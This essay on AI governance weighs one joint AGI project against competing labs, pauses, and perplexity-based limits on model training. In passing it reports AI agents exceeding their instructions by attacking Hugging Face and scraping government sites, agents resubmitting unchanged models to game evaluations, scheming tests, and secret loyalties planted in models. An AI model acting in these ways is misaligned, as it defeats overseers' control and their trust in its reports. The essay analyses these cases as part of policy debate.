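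Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. A single project would have no competitor with comparable systems, would work more closely with the US government, and would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover that somebody had given the AI a secret loyalty to a small group, which could make a coup easier. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models and could adopt checks and balances. But powerful leaders could later abandon these policies, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors just by deciding to.

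This argument is mostly about politics, but it also applies to knowledge. A rival lab that could discover a secret loyalty could also discover that a safety claim was wrong. Hadshar and Davidson don't estimate how much safety research competition produces, and they mention the loss of innovation only as something that might slow the US down. They describe their note as rough.

### The critics' reply

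Critics replied that the note had left out an important argument, which compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. An aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not protect anyone, because destroying things is often easier than defending them. On this view, people should draw as few balls as possible, inspect each one carefully, and use any aligned system to improve the odds before drawing again.

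A defender of the note answered that one good lab might help all the others. It could share a solution, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would make every developer take the danger more seriously. The defender thought this benefit would probably outweigh the danger from extra projects for the next few years, but that the danger could easily become greater than the benefit once AI was superhuman.

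Much of the disagreement was about whether companies would share. One critic thought that if a company shared a solution that worked on much more capable systems, there was about a 75% chance it would meaningfully change the risk, but doubted that a company would give its competitors something so valuable. Companies do share some safety work. Anthropic, for example, released its auditing tool Petri for anyone to use. But companies are probably more willing to share a tool that finds faults than a training method that improves their own models.

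The same arithmetic applies to theft as to catastrophe. In the critic's invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there were three projects and the attacker split its effort between them, it might have only a 33% chance of stealing each model, but a 70% chance of stealing at least one. A single project could also spend more on security, although Hadshar and Davidson think it would attract more serious attacks.

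### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

A joint project can spread its researchers across several organisations. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill sets out a design that borrows from Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The members would fund the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

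The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which company to hire and when to release a model, would need two thirds. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. In MacAskill's draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The limit could change over time.

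If the project hired one company, the member countries would be betting on that company's approach to alignment. If it hired several, it could keep some of the variety that competing labs provide. Outsiders could still experiment on models below the limit, but they would need the project's help to test their methods on the most capable systems.

MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea, for two reasons he gives in a footnote. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately, and more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If companies will solve alignment in order to sell better products, governments have less reason to build a monopoly and risk the dangers that Hadshar and Davidson describe.

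There is some evidence for this hope, because companies have adopted many safety methods that also improve their products. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, observes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Commercial incentives also work best for fixing faults that customers notice.

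### Do the labs make different bets?

The argument for several labs depends on the labs trying different things. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Area | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 24% |
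| Robustness | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| Designing systems that are safe from the start | 3% |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1% |
| Safety among several interacting AI systems | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0% |

Nearly two thirds of the papers were in the first two areas. Anthropic had written most of those on interpretability, so there was some specialisation. Delaney and colleagues suggested that companies have a reason to work on human feedback, because it makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass the company. They saw little reason to expect companies to become much keener on studying deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design. The count leaves out unpublished research, which may be especially common in robustness because publishing a defence can help attackers.

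At least one gap has since narrowed. In 2024 academics and nonprofits were exploring control, but none of the three companies had published a paper on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists all three among the organisations working on it. Here the idea came from outside the labs, which later took it up. A joint project could also take up outsiders' ideas if it let them study its models.

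The 2025 review also describes differences between the labs. Google DeepMind had published a general plan for making AGI safe, while OpenAI had no public alignment agenda and no named successor to the Superalignment team. xAI's safety teams nominally focused on misuse. DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, after they did badly in practical tests. But Anthropic kept publishing tools for tracing the steps a model takes internally. If one lab's judgement about interpretability is wrong, the other lab's work may make up for it.

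But the post-training teams at most labs rely on the same basic method, which Arb Research calls iterative alignment. Developers look at what a model does, train it to do better, and repeat. The reviewers very roughly estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work this way. They list assumptions behind the method, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, and that training for what people want will also remove what they don't want. If one of these is false, most labs could fail together. (The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information.)

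*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment methods with seven general ways they could fail. The three cheapest are RLHF, a version of RLHF in which AI gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong supervision. They share almost all their weaknesses, including early deception by the model and tasks on which answers are no easier to check than to produce. More expensive methods have different weaknesses. One such method is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. The comparison is based on the researchers' judgement, not on tests, and they call it highly exploratory.

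If they are right, competing labs each develop their own version of the cheap methods, and none can afford the expensive ones, which would fail in different ways from the cheap ones. The paper suggests that publicly funded projects would be better able to pursue the expensive methods. A joint project might therefore produce a more useful variety of methods than several companies would, even with fewer leaders.

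Labs also tend to set similar rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on the dangers of their most advanced models. In 2024, METR noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, to decide when to strengthen protections. A danger that appeared below the thresholds could catch many companies unprepared at once.

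### Testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. If the two companies had the same blind spots, the exchange should have revealed little.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but invented more facts. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

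Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models it tested. Of these, o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The two companies' models had different weaknesses, but their tests were more alike. OpenAI wrote that many of Anthropic's tests closely matched its own research agenda, though some covered areas it had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. This overlap makes the exchange less reassuring, because two companies that look for the same faults could both miss others. OpenAI also warned that the comparisons were not exact, since each company knew its own models better.

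Models can behave differently even without competition between companies. In a study with over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between conflicting principles, researchers working with Anthropic found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently, as did models from the same company. If a joint project trained several models, they might therefore behave quite differently from one another, but this would not show that the project was trying different ways to align them.

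### Rival teams inside one project

The best arrangement in the earlier table was one project with three independent approaches. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a single project can work this way. According to Scherer, US officials at first backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four into production. Experts changed their ranking of the five several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered centrifuges one of the best options, but the method proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the plant in November 1942. If officials had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again.

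The Manhattan Project could measure how much material each method produced. Leaders choosing between alignment teams would have to rely more on their own opinions, as OpenAI's leaders may have done when they refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. Scherer also warns that one organisation's attempts may be correlated if it favours certain broad technical approaches. Anthropic's AI agents drifted towards similar methods even without a manager telling them to.

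A joint project could protect its teams by giving each one its own leaders and a guaranteed share of the chips for several years. The teams could work separately at first, so that they didn't all adopt the same early idea, and then look for faults in one another's results. Even if the teams were only partly independent, the project would be no more dangerous than one with a single approach, as long as no team could build or release a superhuman system by itself. If each team could, the project would recreate the danger of three competing labs.

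Somebody would still have to decide whether any team had succeeded. If three labs are competing, one that wrongly believes it has a solution can go ahead even if the other two disagree. If each lab independently has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A joint project that required all three teams to agree would reduce the chance to one in 8,000 if their judgements were independent. If all three relied on the same flawed test and so made the mistake together, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single lab.

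## Slowing down while nobody knows how to align superhuman AI

If every team in a joint project reported that it had no way to align a superhuman system, the project could still decide not to build one. This is the best reply to the objection that resources can't make up for missing knowledge. The project would be safe from such a system without understanding alignment, because a system that doesn't exist can't deceive its developers or escape from them.

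Even companies with rivals sometimes pause training for a short time. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September, after its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Some agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI had also stopped in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both times, OpenAI could stop before it had explained why the agents misbehaved. Deciding to start again was harder. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but additional safeguards may still be too few, and the company expected to have to pause again.

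A company with close rivals can't stop for long. President Trump said the same week that the US would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A joint project could wait for years if its members agreed to, but only some kinds of research would benefit much from the extra time.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI distinguished research that many people can do at once from research that has to proceed step by step. Observing how current models behave can mostly be done in parallel, because a thousand people can study a thousand behaviours. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is mostly step-by-step work. Soares's examples of such work are Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required somebody to spend years reworking the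 basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation of researchers, who learn a half-right theory when young and can then see what is wrong with it.

If none of the work overlaps, the time to a solution is

T = S + W / N

where S is the number of years of step-by-step work, W is the number of researcher-years of divisible work, and N is the number of researchers. Suppose that W is 6,000. The table shows how long the research takes with three sizes of staff.

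| Researchers | Years needed if S is 1 | Years needed if S is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 11 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 60,000 | 1.1 | 10.1 |

If only one of the eleven years of work has to be done step by step, a rich project could finish in two years by hiring ten times as many people. If ten of the years have to be done that way, no number of researchers could finish in under ten years, so a project that expected to build superhuman AI in five would fail however much it spent. Delaying superhuman AI by five years would help that project more than hiring 50,000 more researchers.

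Soares believes that alignment needs a lot of both step-by-step work and work that can be divided among researchers, and that the step-by-step work is the bottleneck. In his example, the step-by-step work takes 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, so bringing AGI forward by two years makes success impossible, even if researchers get 900 researcher-years of divisible work done in exchange. He was criticising people who justify working on AI capabilities by the alignment research it makes possible. He thinks they use up time for step-by-step work, which is scarcer, to get more divisible work done.

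He gives no measurements, and his examples come from fields where people did all the thinking. AI might shorten the steps themselves. If an agent could do a year of a theorist's thinking in a week, ten years of step-by-step work would take ten weeks. But the agents would have to be good at conceptual research, and each step would have to be right before the next one began. Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research identified conceptual research as the hardest kind for people to check. Some steps, such as waiting for a large training run to finish, also take a fixed time however fast the researcher thinks.

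### Early or late

MacAskill wants a pause of a few months during the most dangerous stage because he expects far more labour to go into safety once AI systems can do research. He argues in a footnote to the Forethought proposal that a month of delay should therefore achieve more after that point than before it. He thinks the AI researchers would not have to be perfectly aligned, because if they were only about as capable as people, developers could control them or simply pay them as they would pay human staff.

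If the research can be divided among many workers, AI agents could greatly increase how much gets done during a pause. Six months of work by 600 people comes to 300 researcher-years. Adding AI agents equivalent to 30,000 more people would raise that to over 15,000. If each step depends on the one before, a six-month pause provides half a year of work with or without the agents, unless they also think faster. MacAskill's argument is therefore strongest if alignment is mainly short of labour, as Anthropic's researchers believed when they built their automated alignment researchers.

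Soares anticipated this argument. In an imaginary conversation, a conscientious capabilities researcher proposes to keep building for now and stop at the brink, when the best scientists will have a dangerous mind to study and will want to study it. Soares replies that little time will be left at that point. He predicts that several developers will make the same discoveries at about the same time, the important ideas will already be public, thieves will get past weak security, and excited people will convince themselves that it is fine to continue. Even if he were wrong about this, the plan would still assume that alignment requires little step-by-step research.

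A joint project with a monopoly would remove some of these dangers because its members would have no close rivals, but its leaders could still persuade themselves to go on. A late pause also leaves less room for error, since the project has to recognise the right moment while its systems are improving at their fastest. MIRI therefore wants governments to halt AI development much earlier. In 2025 its governance researchers drafted an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs and restrict research on better training algorithms. These limits would apply well before AI could take over the research.

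Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends something close to this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing. He doubts that people will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help, and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary.

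### Would a pause starve alignment research?

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, who worked on interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, argued in an essay on the EA Forum that a pause would probably backfire. People learn to align AI, she wrote, by training real systems, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If they stopped building better systems, they would lose this feedback and fall back on theory. She thought the field had done poor research in the years before large language models, when it was in something like a pause. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving during a pause, so AI would jump ahead suddenly when it ended, leaving researchers less time to learn from each new level of capability.

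The argument about feedback is much weaker against a pause in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), agrees that there was little reason to pause in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. A pause in training would still let researchers study existing models, many of which misbehave in ways that nobody fully understands.

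Belrose's argument would be strong again once researchers had learned most of what they could from current models. Both she and Yudkowsky think that some problems appear only in more capable systems. Belrose infers that people have to build those systems to learn about the problems, while Yudkowsky infers that people will first meet the worst problems in a system that can kill them. They disagree about whether developers will survive their mistakes at each new level of capability, and studying weaker models for longer can't fully settle that.

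Her point about a jump still applies. Researchers call the unused progress that builds up during a pause an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that nearly every way of slowing AI creates one, whether of algorithms, computing power or models that developers have trained but not used. They answer that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time spent advancing step by step does good. Developers might also lift the limits gradually or never, and then the jump would not happen.

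Suppose a three-year pause ends and capability returns to its old trend within six months. Researchers have gained three years with today's models, but they have only six months to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken three and a half years. This is a good trade for the kind of work Soares has in mind, because theorists lose little by working with older models, but a bad one if researchers can learn what matters only from newer models. MacAskill's argument supports the same conclusion as Belrose's here, since he also thinks the later months are the productive ones.

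### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still called it imperative to build smarter AI, but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

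Under conditional restraint, a project stops at a line and continues only when it meets a condition. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That criticism is fair if developers choose the condition themselves and can always meet it. A condition that a developer could fail would make the limit real, but only if someone can tell whether the developer has failed it.

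The suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called for shared limits a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. He proposed to base them on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gives the words (strictly, tokens) that really come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

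perplexity = e^(loss), where loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below a certain value. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained meaningful while many benchmarks have become too easy, and that lower perplexity has accompanied progress in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

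On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, and doesn't capture what the model gains from later reinforcement learning.

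凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it first, even though it is less capable, scoring 137 to o3's 149.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could very easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is as able as before. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. A developer could cheat less obviously by making the model with a perplexity of 8 give one word in a hundred a probability of one in a trillion. Its perplexity would rise to about 10.3,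 so it would appear to comply comfortably with a limit requiring at least 9. An auditor who read the training code and tried to bring out the hidden ability might notice. But Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone could always say what counts as cheating, since a company might have honest reasons to train for something other than predicting the next word.

Kaplan's remaining objection, the most important one for alignment, is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Limiting the wrong stage of training could therefore make models more dangerous. Choosing the right stage requires some knowledge of where misalignment comes from, and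 that is part of the missing knowledge.

A complete halt avoids this difficulty. Banning the training of models above a certain size, or requiring a company to keep its data centres off, requires no theory of misalignment and only a rough measure of capability. A more selective limit gives up fewer benefits, but people need to know more to set it in the right place. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal because it would slow progress somewhat and give companies a standard they could improve.

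Kaplan also wants to measure a model's capability after all of its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing related figures on AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of computing power. Most of these are harder to measure than loss. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* observes that companies justify deploying a model partly by showing an upper limit on the risk it could pose, and that tests are becoming too easy to establish that limit. It suggests giving models problems that nobody has solved. This would identify some very capable models, but a model that failed to solve an open problem in mathematics might still be able to hack into a bank.

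### Starting again

A project that is unsure how capable its system is can stop early, but if it is unsure whether its safeguards work, erring on the side of caution means never resuming. Pachocki's limits would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", and someone has to choose a milestone that shows the next system is safe. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report has shown how hard that is even for systems much weaker than superhuman ones.

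The pressure to resume makes the test less reliable. If an assessment wrongly approves an unsafe system 5% of the time and its errors are independent, a developer who changes something after each failure without fixing the problem has a 64% chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 attempts. Anthropic's agents resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of a lucky score, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a stronger reason to keep trying. A joint project could limit the number of attempts and have outsiders choose new tests each time. Lifland expects disputes over blocking a model to be unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, but he still thinks governments should have the power to block one.

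In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Under Lifland's rule, developers should not build dangerously capable systems until they know with high confidence how to make them safe. The two rules lead to the same decision once the evidence is clear. Until then, developers could continue more slowly under Amodei's rule but would have to stop under Lifland's.

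The mathematician Olle Häggström describes this disagreement with a car in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the driver should stop. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he corrects the 50 to 85, because Anthropic had now said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Slowing down helps a driver who can see a few metres ahead or who expects the fog to lift. If he can see nothing and the fog is not going to lift, slowing down only delays his reaching the edge.

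The 14 days are also a very small version of the pause MacAskill wants, because Anthropic could use the new model for safety research during them. Lifland's group estimates that following this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but all of these delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

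### What waiting costs

A pause that produces no new knowledge only postpones the problem, and the incentive to break it grows. If unused algorithms would improve capability by 10% a year, a developer that defected after one year would gain about 10%, and one that defected after five years would gain about 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Someone could also steal or leak the discoveries. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to limit research on algorithms too, which would reduce the reward for defecting, but inspectors can count chips in a data centre much more easily than ideas in a researcher's notebook. (Taking a rising share of labour away from capability research, as in the race equations, would also leave less unused progress behind.)

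If alignment turns out to be easy, slowing down means that people go without AI's benefits for longer. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superhuman AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths that AI could have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so on this count a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. This calculation leaves out benefits other than survival and assumes that the delay lowers the risk.

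### What each belief about difficulty recommends

The right length of delay depends on how dangerous it is to build now and how fast research reduces the danger. We can compare different beliefs about these by scoring a good outcome as 100 and a catastrophe as 0, then subtracting 1 for each year of planned delay. That penalty is larger than the deaths during the delay would justify on their own. We also assume a 3% chance each year that the delay breaks down and somebody builds a system as dangerous as one built today.

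| Belief | Chance of catastrophe: now, after 1 year, after 10 years | Build now | Wait 1 year | Wait 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1%, 0.5%, 0% | 99 | 98 | 90 |
| It is hard, but mostly divisible | 50%, 25%, 10% | 50 | 73 | 69 |
| It is hard and mostly step-by-step | 90%, 88%, 30% | 10 | 11 | 44 |
| Research makes no progress | 90%, 90%, 90% | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Amodei's hope for an extra year or two best fits the second row, while Lifland's call for many years fits the third. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei must believe "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. If alignment instead needs a theory that takes ten years to develop, a short pause would achieve almost nothing, however well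 Anthropic used it.

The last row seems to favour building at once only because the table assumes that the project will eventually build. If the project never had to build, it should refuse for as long as it could, provided it valued a world without superhuman AI at more than 10. The table also counts each year of delay only as a loss, but when catastrophe is likely, delay gives everyone alive more years before it happens.

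A long wait is worthwhile only if it is likely to last. If the chance of breakdown each year is 20% instead of 3%, the ten-year wait in the third row scores 6, which is worse than building now. Someone who thinks alignment is a hard problem that gets solved step by step therefore has the strongest reason to want an enforceable agreement among all capable developers, and benefits least from one company's promise to wait.

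Someone who found the first three beliefs equally likely should prefer the ten-year wait, which scores 68 on average, compared with 61 for one year and 53 for building now. Waiting lowers the score by about nine points if alignment is easy and raises it by 34 if alignment is hard and step-by-step. If the project could learn which belief was true and then choose the best policy for it, the average would rise to 72.

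It may be easier to learn how hard alignment is than to solve it. Researchers who expect it to be hard and those who expect it to be easy could each predict which failures should appear in models weaker than people, then test those predictions. But if the worst failures appear only near or above human level, both sides would make the same predictions about every system that is safe to test, and the project would have to choose how long to wait without knowing which side was right.
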